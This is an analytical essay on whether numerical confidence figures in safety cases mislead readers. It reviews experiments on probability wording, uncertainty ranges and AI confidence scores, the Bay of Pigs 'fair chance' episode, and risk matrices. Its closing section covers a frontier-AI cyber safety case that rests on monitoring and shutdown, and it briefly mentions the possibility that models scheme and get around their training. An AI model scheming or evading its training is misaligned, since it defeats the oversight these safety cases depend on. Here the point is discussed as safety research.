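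Teoh and colleagues had to limit their comparison to Waymo because other companies publish little or no mileage for their driverless cars. They recommend requiring companies to report this mileage by month and location, which NHTSA still does not do.

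## Experiments on how people respond to numerical estimates

Graydon and Holloway's argument depends on the claim that some readers trust an assessment more when it is expressed as a number. The Yakima case supports this, but the physicist there also had other reasons to trust the machine. Experiments can separate the number's effect from those other reasons by giving people the same information in different forms. Researchers have run many such experiments, mostly on national security, health and economic news. The results support the claim for some readers and some kinds of number, but not in general.

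### Numbers and words in military decisions

US intelligence agencies often write "likely" instead of a percentage, partly because they fear that a number would imply more rigour than they intend. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this fear, which is close to Graydon and Holloway's. They gave 208 national security officials, most of them military officers, fictional scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to a local security force. In the hostage scenario, some officials, chosen at random, read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a compound in Syria, and others read that the chance was 65 percent. The officials then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

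Average support for action was 0.10 points lower among the officials who read numbers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If numbers made shaky judgements look solid, support should have been higher. The drop was clearer in two other groups. Among 199 officials on another military course, who read only the hostage scenario, support was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Among 1,458 people recruited online, it was 0.45 points lower with numbers. People who read numbers were also more willing to wait for more information. In the second group of officials, support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers.

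According to the paper's abstract, numbers make decision-makers "less willing to support risky actions". That fairly describes the second and third groups, but the 208 officials who read all three scenarios showed no clear overall effect.

The drop in support may also have little to do with the use of numbers. To turn phrases into percentages, Friedman and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100 into seven equal parts and used a round number near the middle of each. "Unlikely" became 35 percent, but an earlier review that they cite found that people usually take it to mean about 16 percent. In the hostage scenario, the numerical version gave a 52 percent chance of finding and rescuing the hostages and a 35 percent chance of hurting civilians. With the usual meanings of the phrases, the verbal version implied about 59 percent and 16 percent. The numerical version therefore described a worse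 mission, which would tend to make people more cautious. The people who read the verbal version did see a scale with the seven phrases in order, which may have reduced the difference.

Every version also stated that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. The experiment tested numbers with a warning attached, whereas safety figures often reach the public without one. It is still good evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that any probability makes people bolder. It also counts against the subtler worry that readers give more weight to numbers, which should have made good odds look better and bad odds look worse. Numbers did not raise support even when the odds were good, and they lowered it most when the odds were middling.

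### Producing the numbers

In a second experiment, the same 208 officials and 1,561 people recruited online answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from the seven phrases. Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the correct answer, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better. Officials who used numbers had scores 14 percent worse than those who used words, and the gap in the online group was 11 percent.

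The cause was overconfidence. Officials who gave percentages strayed 26 points from 50 percent on average, compared with 19 points for those who used words. Suppose someone says "95 percent" about statements that are true 80 percent of the time. The average score is

0.8 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.1825

Someone who said "80 percent" about the same statements would score 0.16. The overconfident score is 14 percent worse, which happens to match the gap among the officials. One possible reason for the overconfidence is that people who are nearly sure start at 100 percent and come down only to 90 or 95, whereas "very likely" leaves more room for doubt.

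The size of the gap depends on how the researchers score the phrases. When they use the meanings people usually give the phrases, the gap among officials shrinks from 14 to 6 percent. Most of the original gap also came from the worst estimators, since it falls to 5 percent without the bottom quarter of officials. In the better half, there was no clear difference between numbers and words.

This result matters for safety cases because most methods for calculating confidence rely on inputs from experts. If engineers behave like these officials, asking them for percentages will produce overconfident inputs, especially from those with the poorest judgement. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

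### Irrelevant mathematics

The officials compared a number with a phrase that meant roughly the same thing. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested something closer to an impressive method that the reader cannot follow. In the experiment, 200 people with postgraduate degrees read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing and one on job seekers with criminal records, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One of the abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an added sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times, which made no sense there.

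The equation raised the rating by 4.7 points on average. The standard deviation, which measures how much the result varied from person to person, was 21 points, so the effect was about 0.2 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call that small. It depended on what people had studied:

| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
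| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |

This pattern supports Graydon and Holloway's worry about readers who do not know the method. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100, so experience of reading research did not protect them. Eriksson cites a similar result in which non-experts, but not neuroscientists, found explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying when they included irrelevant facts about the brain.

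But this is a single experiment, and some of the groups were small. The medicine group had only 16 people, so its result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 11. Eriksson also did not test whether mathematical training caused the difference between groups. An equation isn't a safety figure either, though the Dempster–Shafer formulas behind some confidence figures would probably look much like one to a hospital manager.

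### Precise numbers and confident advisers

The only source of unearned trust named in Graydon and Holloway's citation is false precision. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) tested whether people take precision as a sign that an adviser is confident. According to HuffPost, the idea is that someone who says 3,012 seems surer than someone who says 3,000.

The Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science* describes one experiment, a game based on the television show "The Price Is Right". Players estimated the prices of three objects after seeing suggestions from audience members, then chose which of those people should advise them in later rounds. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* gives "$60" and "$63" as examples of the suggestions. Players preferred advisers whose suggestions had been more precise. According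 to the association's fuller account, *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, charlatans could exploit this preference.

The habit has some basis. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people gave under uncertainty and found that those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate and to come from more confident people. A person who says $63 may well know something about the price. But a computer prints as many digits as its programmer specifies, so extra digits in a computed risk estimate may mean nothing.

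A larger experiment on health risks found a slight effect in the opposite direction. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, asked 3,422 American adults to imagine using a website that calculates their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The site gave each person a risk of about 2 percent, with zero to three decimal places, such as 2.1 or 2.133 percent. Between 7 and 10 percent more people found the risk highly believable when it was a whole number than when it had decimals. People also remembered the whole number better. But the difference in average believability was tiny, and when people saw two versions, most considered them equally believable.

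One explanation is that precision impresses people only when they think somebody could know the answer that exactly. An object in a game show has an exact price, but it's hard to see how a website could know anyone's cancer risk to a thousandth of a percent. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a 2022 review, describes a similar principle, that a single exact prediction of something incalculable makes the speaker less credible. It also reports that readers generally trust numerical estimates more than verbal ones, because readers assume that somebody has measured or calculated something. That finding is the most direct support for Graydon and Holloway's claim, but it also suggests that the claim may not hold when readers doubt that anyone could have worked out the figure.

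*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports experiments in which people who did badly on a test of careful thinking took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify it. A figure such as "99.999 percent confident" might therefore reassure some readers of a safety case and alarm others.

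### Adding a range

If people trust a bare number too much, whoever publishes it could print a range beside it. Officials often fear that this would damage their credibility. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested that fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers.

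In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third read that the estimate "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the bare estimate, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. Trust in the report's writers was almost the same with the range as with the bare estimate, but lower with the caveat.

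*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17 percent of people in their seventies who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. The range, when shown, was 10 to 34 percent. The table gives the changes in trust, in standard deviations, compared with the number alone. The first two rows combine the four online experiments.

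| Added to the number | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Range (van der Bles and colleagues) | −0.15 | no clear change |
| Verbal caveat (van der Bles and colleagues) | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Range (Kerr and colleagues) | −0.11 | no clear change |
| Verbal caveat (Kerr and colleagues) | −0.19 | −0.09 |

In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, of 2,309 people in Britain, a range had no clear effect on trust in the number or its source, even when the number was a forecast. The two teams overlap, so the replication is not fully independent, but the result has held up across many topics and countries. Results from before 2020 were more mixed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older surveys on environmental health risks in which 25 to 49 percent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it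 as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

The BBC experiment was the most realistic. Each reader of a live article saw one of three statements: that unemployment had risen to 3.9 percent, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9 percent with a range from 3.7 to 4.1. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no clear effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. The word "estimated" alone had no clear effect on any of these, so it is a poor way to warn people about a doubtful figure.

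These results weaken the excuse that error bands must be left out to preserve trust. A range beside the core-melt figure in the 1975 reactor study's summary would probably have reduced readers' trust only slightly. One range that van der Bles and colleagues tested was also very wide, from 17,000 to 215,000 around a fall of 116,000 in unemployment. It did not clearly reduce trust when it appeared next to the central estimate, but it did when it appeared alone or as "±99,000".

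However, readers may not notice how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, people found the number about equally uncertain. A reader of a safety case might likewise treat a twofold error and a hundredfold error as the same vague warning.

Adding a range to a number can make it more persuasive. In 12 studies with 17,615 people, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave participants numerical advice with or without a confidence interval, and rewarded them for good answers. In all but one study, people were at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with an interval. That is useful if the interval is sound, but readers who noticed the reactor study's overly narrow error band might have trusted the estimate more because of it. Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don't Know* gives the example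 of British migration statistics, where the published range covered only sampling error, but the survey turned out to have systematically missed migrants.

### Labelling the evidence

A range covers the error that the method can calculate, but the bigger doubt about an unvalidated figure is about the method itself. An experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic came closer to testing how people respond to that doubt. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed 1,191 American adults a graphic in which eye protection cut the chance of infection or transmission from 16 percent to 5.5 percent. Some versions called the quality of the evidence "high", some called it "low", and some did not mention it.

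On a seven-point scale, trust in the information averaged 4.68 with the "high" label, 4.48 with no label and 4.07 with the "low" label. The difference between "high" and no label was too small to be clear, but the "low" label reduced trust by a quarter of a standard deviation compared with no label. People therefore trusted an unlabelled figure about as much as a well-supported one. This fits the third step of Graydon and Holloway's argument, that the trust is unearned, because readers trusted the figure without knowing its basis.

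Schneider and colleagues offer another explanation, that people start from a neutral view and react more strongly to bad news about evidence than to good news. Either way, a plain warning had some effect on trust. It didn't clearly change how likely people said they were to wear eye protection, although an earlier experiment with 949 people found a small difference between the "low" and "high" labels. Nobody in either experiment was given the claim in words alone, so the results cannot show whether the number itself caused the extra trust.

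### Confidence scores from AI systems

Some AI systems show a confidence score with each answer, and these scores are often too high. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

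Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident system noticed that its scores were too high. The group adopted the system's advice 70 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for people whose system gave accurate scores, and adopted more of its wrong answers. The advice improved their accuracy by 7 percentage points instead of 12. The inflated scores directly caused worse decisions, which is the fourth step of Graydon and Holloway's argument. But scores that were too low did about as much damage, because people rejected good advice. Every group saw scores, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without any.

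In a second experiment, another 126 people learned whether their system was overconfident or underconfident and whether each answer was right. About three quarters of those given inaccurate scores recognised that the scores were inaccurate. But they also lost trust in the system's answers and rejected more good advice, so their overall results did not clearly improve. Warning people that a figure is unreliable can evidently make them ignore useful information too.

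People can do better with more practice. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 rounds in which they saw an AI system's answer and confidence score, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. With an overconfident system, people's accuracy rose from 55 percent in the first ten rounds to 87 percent in the last ten, about as high as with a system whose scores were not skewed. People had more trouble when high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong, and 44 percent of that group never properly learned to read the scores.

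Safety assessors seldom get this kind of feedback. Each participant in this experiment saw 50 outcomes in about nine minutes, while an assessor might wait years for one. Oppenheimer told InvestmentNews that people who are confidently wrong may later lose other people's trust, but that helps only if somebody finds out they were wrong.

### The missing experiment on safety cases

None of these experiments used a safety case. Most participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on a text, and the national security officials had no long technical argument to check either. A direct test would give assessors the same safety case with and without an unvalidated figure and compare their decisions.

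Researchers could write eight short safety cases for devices like the infusion pump and plant a serious flaw in four of them, such as a clamp and an alarm that depend on the same sensor. The flaws would provide a right answer, which the military scenarios lacked. Each assessor would read all eight cases, one sound and one flawed in each of these forms:

| Overall assessment in the safety case | What the comparison would test |
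|---|---|
| None | Whether any overall verdict makes assessors less careful |
| A phrase, such as "the evidence is convincing" | The effect of words |
| "95 percent confident" | The effect of an unvalidated number |
| "95 percent confident", with a note that nobody has tested the method | Whether a warning removes the extra trust |

The researchers would randomly assign the form in which each assessor saw each case. They would first ask other assessors what probability the phrase suggests, and replace 95 percent with that figure if it differed. Otherwise the number and the phrase might express different degrees of confidence, as they probably did in the hostage scenario.

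Assessors would approve each device, reject it or ask for more evidence, and list any problems they found. If Graydon and Holloway are right, the bare number should lead them to approve more flawed devices, or find fewer flaws, than the phrase does. More approvals alone would not show that they are right, because an assessor who approves more of the sound devices is making better decisions.

This design would still favour the critics of numbers, since every figure in it is high and none contains information about the flaws. A fairer test would add cases with scores for the individual subclaims. Engineers would produce these scores using Bloomfield and Rushby's method, without knowing where the flaws were. If the scores helped assessors find the flaws, the method would have some of the evidence it now lacks.

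Recruiting enough assessors would be difficult. Diemert and colleagues found 19 practitioners to interview. If the bare number changes assessors' ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation, as the "low" label did for eye protection, a study with a separate group for each form would need about 250 people per group, or 1,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between any two forms. About 125 people in all would give the same chance if each assessor rated every form and their ratings of different cases were moderately correlated.

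The sample should include managers as well as engineers who know the method, because Eriksson's results suggest that the two groups could respond very differently. If only the managers trusted the bare number too much, that would be a reason to keep it in the technical argument but leave it out of the summary.

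## Words and colour grids in place of numbers: the Bay of Pigs and the risk matrix

A summary that leaves out a probability usually uses a coloured grid or a phrase such as "very unlikely" instead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961 as a case where such a phrase went wrong. About 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro and surrendered two days later.

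### A "fair chance" of success

Soon after taking office, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed forces, to review the CIA's plan. At that stage about 800 exiles were to land near the city of Trinidad and hold a beachhead until other Cubans joined them. Castro had an army of 32,000 and at least 200,000 militia. The Chiefs were fairly positive about the landing itself in their review, reproduced in the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*. But they called the supply arrangements "marginal at best" and wrote that ultimate success would take a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. They still concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

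According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the Chiefs had privately agreed that the chance of success was about 30 percent. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the review, later said he had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were good. In 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

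Besides the phrase, the Chiefs' reluctance to criticise the plan misled people. Bates and Rosenbloom (1998), in *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard case history, write that Gray's committee was more pessimistic than the final review. The Chiefs toned down the committee's assessment because they saw the invasion as the CIA's business, and Kennedy's new officials took their lack of criticism for approval. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, seems to have understood the odds better. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, he told the official inquiry that the Chiefs had considered the plan "marginal" and that the chance of an uprising had seemed to be four or five out of ten. He said this after the invasion had failed, so hindsight may have coloured his memory.

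It is also unclear what the 30 percent assumed, and a reader who didn't know would find it no clearer than "fair chance". The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* says the "fair chance" depended on significant local support within the first two days. If the 30 percent did too, and the chance of such support was the four or five out of ten that McNamara gave for an uprising, the overall chance was only 12 to 15 percent.

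### How much the phrase mattered

The Chiefs gave the plan a "fair chance" when it was to land at Trinidad. Kennedy thought that too conspicuous and asked for a quieter site, and the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs. If the invasion failed, the exiles were supposed to escape to the mountains, but these were now eighty miles away, beyond a swamp. The director of the Chiefs' staff said they spent at most 48 hours on the new plan. They still preferred Trinidad, but McNamara told the inquiry he had understood that they preferred the Bay of Pigs. A percentage in the first review would not have prevented that misunderstanding.

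Kennedy's advisers also had numbers. Bates and Rosenbloom quote Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, as recalling that Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, put the chances of success at "about two out of three" and called failure almost impossible. Officers who visited the exiles' training camp put the odds against surprising Castro at 85 to 15 and reported that the invasion would fail without surprise, which implies at most a 15 percent chance of success. A president who saw both figures could have asked why they differed so much. If he had seen only Bissell's, he would have been worse off than with the phrase "a fair chance".

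Investigators mostly blamed the defeat on things other than the phrase. The State Department's *Memorandum No. 2 From the Cuba Study Group to President Kennedy* (1961) lists the immediate causes. The exiles ran out of ammunition because Castro's planes sank or drove off their supply ships, and the planes had survived partly because Kennedy cancelled an air strike. The CIA's inspector general mainly blamed the agency's incompetence, according to a professor quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Neither explanation addresses why Kennedy approved the invasion, the decision that the phrase could have affected. But Robert Kennedy thought the most influential paper in that decision was a Marine colonel's enthusiastic report on the exiles, written four days before the landing.

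The episode therefore shows how a writer and a reader can understand the same phrase differently, but it is weak evidence that writing "30 percent" would have stopped the invasion.

### Sherman Kent's scale

Sherman Kent, who helped write the US government's main intelligence estimates, had run into the same problem ten years earlier. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes an estimate from March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

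Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. They had agreed on the wording without noticing that they disagreed about the odds. The same could easily happen to a panel that calls the evidence in a safety case "convincing". Asking each member for a percentage would reveal the disagreement, even if none of the percentages had a validated basis.

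With a colleague, Kent drew up a scale. Their first version had eleven phrases, but they decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and cut it to five:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93 percent | 6 points |
| Probable | 75 percent | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50 percent | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30 percent | 10 points |
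| Almost certainly not | 7 percent | 5 points |

No phrase on the scale covers 12 to 20 percent. Kent reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted to ban "serious possibility" and similar phrases.

On this scale, the Chiefs would have written that the plan would "probably not" succeed, which is much harder to misread than "a fair chance". But Kent saw a problem with this same figure. A 30 percent chance of something important deserves attention, and calling it "improbable" can make it sound negligible, so he added a few more words.

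Kent called his opponents "poets". One of them accused him of giving language "a bogus precision" through artificial definitions, a complaint similar to the one engineers make about unvalidated figures. The poets also wanted to keep phrases such as "may well", so that writers could hint at odds when the evidence didn't support "probably". Kent called this fudging. But he admitted they were right that a reader who doesn't know the scale will miss the intended meaning, however carefully the writer uses it.

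Misunderstandings can get worse when groups define the same words differently. The analysts who interpreted aerial photographs had carefully defined their own terms, and Kent reckoned that their "possible" matched his "probable" and their "probable" matched his "almost certain". Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

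Kent gave up on an official vocabulary. US intelligence agencies later adopted scales with seven bands, but they do not always use them. Their 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included such a scale, yet Friedman and colleagues point out that none of the key judgements used the scale's phrases. The agencies instead wrote that they had "high confidence" or "moderate confidence", which many analysts seem to confuse with probability.

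### How much accuracy words lose

Even if everyone knew the scale and used it, some information would still be lost, because a phrase that covers 87 to 99 percent could mean either 88 or 98. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

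The volunteers gave percentages. Friedman and colleagues rounded each one to the middle of the band that a phrase would cover, then compared the Brier scores (the average squared error, so lower is better) before and after. For example, a forecaster who says "97 percent" and is right 97 percent of the time has an average score of

0.97 × 0.03² + 0.03 × 0.97² = 0.0291

With only three levels of confidence, the 97 becomes 83, the middle of the top third. The score rises to about 0.048, 64 percent worse. With seven equal bands, the 97 becomes 93, and the score is only 6 percent worse.

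These are the average losses in the tournament:

| Scale | All forecasters | Top 2 percent of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two bands, as when analysts write only "we judge that" | 31 percent worse | 562 percent worse |
| Three levels of confidence | 12 percent worse | 236 percent worse |
| Seven equal bands | 2 percent worse | 40 percent worse |
| The seven phrases in official guidance from 2015 | 0.7 percent worse | 6 percent worse |

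The figures for the best forecasters are so high partly because their original scores were close to zero, which makes a small extra error a large percentage. A few questions also raise the average. With two bands, the median loss for this group was 142 percent.

Friedman and colleagues stress that rounding "consistently" loses accuracy, but the loss is small, at 0.7 percent. For most forecasters, seven well-chosen phrases would do almost as well as percentages, as long as every reader took each phrase to mean the middle of its band. Readers can interpret the same phrase very differently, as Kent's board did, so the real loss is probably larger.

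However, nobody in the tournament had to choose between phrases. In the earlier experiment, some national security officials did, and they were more accurate than those who gave percentages. One likely reason for the different results is practice, since the tournament analysis included only people who made at least 25 forecasts in a year. Training and teamwork also helped people make finer distinctions, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference. An engineer who has never had to put a percentage on a claim may be more like the officials than the tournament volunteers.

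Safety cases pose a harder problem for verbal scales because the probabilities are so small. The lowest of seven equal bands runs from 0 to 14 percent, which intelligence agencies call "remote". The chance of losing a Space Shuttle would have been "remote" at management's 1 in 100,000, at the working engineers' 1 in 100 and at the 1 in 10 that NASA calculated decades later. Using only that word would have hidden the disagreement between management and engineers that Feynman investigated.

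However, ordinary forecasters are least reliable at extreme probabilities. Rounding forecasts in the top and bottom bands slightly improved the median score across all forecasters, which suggests that many of those forecasts were too extreme. The tournament had 380 questions, and forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed. Testing whether anyone can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million would take far more questions.

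### How a grid can reverse two risks

A risk matrix is a grid that sorts hazards into bands of likelihood and severity and gives each combination a rating, often a colour. Organisations use risk matrices to assess risks in areas such as highway construction, terrorism and climate change. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that there is little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions. Risk matrices therefore have the same problem as the confidence figures that Graydon and Holloway criticised, though they look less like a calculation.

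A very small matrix is enough to show what can go wrong. Likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each has two bands:

| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 0.5 or more** | Medium | High |
| **Likelihood below 0.5** | Low | Medium |

Say that likelihood is the chance of an accident this year, and that a severity of 1 means a million dollars of damage. Hazard A has a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15. Hazard B has 0.375 for both. The risk, or average loss, is likelihood multiplied by severity:

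A: 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, or $90,000

B: 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.14, or about $141,000

The matrix rates A medium because its likelihood is over the line, however minor the damage would be. It rates B low because B is just below the lines for both likelihood and damage. A manager who starts with the medium hazards will therefore deal with the smaller risk first.

This kind of reversal can happen whenever the ranges of risk covered by two ratings overlap. A low hazard can have a risk of almost 0.25 (just under 0.5 × 0.5), and a medium one can have a risk close to zero. If likelihood and severity are independent and all values are equally common, a random medium hazard is a smaller risk than a random low one about 17 percent of the time. The ratings are certain to give the right order only when one hazard is low and the other high, as in 1 random pair in 8. Cox says typical matrices can correctly and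 unambiguously compare less than 10 percent of hazard pairs.

Being right 83 percent of the time when choosing between a low and a medium hazard is still useful. Cox's harshest criticism is about hazards whose likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the frequent ones are minor and the severe ones are rare. This pattern is common in safety work, partly because engineers try hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

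In an extreme case, likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, as they do for A and B. The matrix then rates a hazard low only if its likelihood is between 0.25 and 0.5, which gives a risk between 0.125 and 0.141. It rates every other hazard medium, though their risks are 0.125 or less. Whenever the matrix ranks one hazard above another, it is therefore wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that this is why Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless". Real hazards rarely follow this pattern, so most matrices will do better than this one.

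Real matrices can have the same problem as invented ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which promotes a quantitative alternative, repeats Cox's example of a matrix from a US military standard that puts two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Talbot (2018), who defends risk matrices, accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. He values them because they produce quick results in a workshop and present complicated information concisely. He also objects that Cox's paper has a poor table of consequences and no proper descriptions of the likelihood bands. Better descriptions would help two people put the same hazard in the same box, but would not help with A and B, which are already in the correct boxes.

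Better bands would help more. If each band covers a factor of ten, and the rating is the sum of the two band numbers, a hazard can have at most ten times the risk of one rated a step higher, and hazards two steps apart are always in the right order. The two-by-two matrix has no such limit, because a medium hazard's severity can be as close to zero as you like. But people using these bands have to estimate likelihood and severity to within a factor of ten, so they still need numbers.

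Wolters Kluwer, which sells safety software, recommends mapping out how accidents could happen and checking that the most important safeguards work, instead of debating whether a likelihood is a 3 or a 4. This is good advice for improving a system, and it resembles the best use of the 1975 reactor study, where engineers found two valves that nobody was testing. But following it doesn't determine whether the system is safe enough for a regulator to approve, or which of two safeguards a manager should pay for.

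Cox's argument also takes the likelihoods and severities as given. If the true likelihood of hazard A is 0.95 instead of 0.6, its risk is slightly higher than B's, and the matrix ranked them correctly by luck. The reversal shows that a matrix can throw away information that good estimates contain, but it doesn't show that anyone's estimates are good. If the Joint Chiefs had written "30 percent", Kennedy would have known what they believed, but he would still have had no evidence that they were right. Leaving a number out is therefore not automatically safer, though that is no reason to trust any particular number.

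## Risk and confidence figures for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, have to decide several times a year whether a new model is safe enough to release. A new model has almost no failure record, and the worst outcomes people fear from AI have never happened, so any probability given for them is unvalidated for now. Some researchers calculate probabilities anyway, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rate the danger in words.

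### Seven inputs for one claim

Barrett and colleagues worked on a safety case based on the claim that an AI model isn't capable enough to help attackers and so poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A developer can test whether a model helps with familiar kinds of attack, but nobody can write a test for a kind that doesn't exist yet, so for those the safety case relies on noticing the attack quickly and switching the model off.

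They wrote out part of this argument in detail. Its main claim is that detecting a new type of attack and taking the model offline will take at most seven days. That allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The claim has seven inputs, and Barrett and colleagues made up a confidence figure for each:

| Input | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, given the evidence | 0.6 |
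| The evidence about monitoring is sound | 0.8 |
| The team revises the safety case within five days, given the evidence | 0.9 |
| The evidence about revision is sound | 0.9 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day, given the evidence | 0.8 |
| The shutdown test resembled real conditions | 0.7 |
| The three stages follow each other without delay | 0.8 |

The product rule gives a confidence of 0.17. For the sum-of-doubts rule, the doubts come to

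0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5

That is more than 1, so the lower bound on confidence is zero. If all the inputs were equal, each would have to be about 99.3 percent to reach 95 percent under either rule. In a whole safety case with 100 inputs, each would have to be about 99.95 percent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify even 99.3 percent for claims about how attackers and executives will behave.

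A lower bound of zero means that these inputs guarantee nothing about the claim, not that the claim is false. Both rules also treat the claim as failed if any one stage overruns, even though detection could take two days and revision three, and the total would still be within seven. On the other hand, the same team and budget might be behind all three stages, so the inputs may not be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby have since dropped both rules for general use.

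Barrett and colleagues also use the figures to decide which defeater to investigate first. One defeater is that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks. Another is that executives might ignore the shutdown protocol because they want to keep the model online. Refuting the first would raise overall confidence from 0.17 to about 0.25, and refuting the second to about 0.20. They score each defeater by combining this gain with the chance that the defeater is correct and the effort needed to find out. The first defeater ranks higher, with a score of 1.38 against 0.85. But the gains are so small compared with the other inputs that they barely affect the scores, so the ranking depends almost entirely on guesses about how likely each defeater is to be correct and how long it would take to investigate.

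The safety case relies on monitoring because nobody can assess attacks that no one has thought of yet, and better arithmetic would not change that. If some doubt remains about the monitoring, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach requires the developer to assess the risk from that doubt, which means assessing the same unknown attacks.

### Language models as a panel of experts

Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they estimated the inputs using 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each assigned a role such as economist or policy analyst. The copies followed the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies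 whose answers had changed less.

They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and since resolved. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans could use more recent information.

This is more testing than most of the methods Graydon and Holloway reviewed had received. But calibration is only part of accuracy. If 40 percent of the questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers "40 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the human forecasters', so some of its advantage may have come from this kind of caution.

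Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to assess eight defeaters to the cyber safety case. Its estimates were between 62 and 73 percent for seven of them and 19 percent for the eighth, that models scheme and get around their training. When the researchers ran the whole process ten times, each estimate varied by only 4 to 7 points, which they took as a strength. But 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, so a panel like this can be wrong by the same amount every time.

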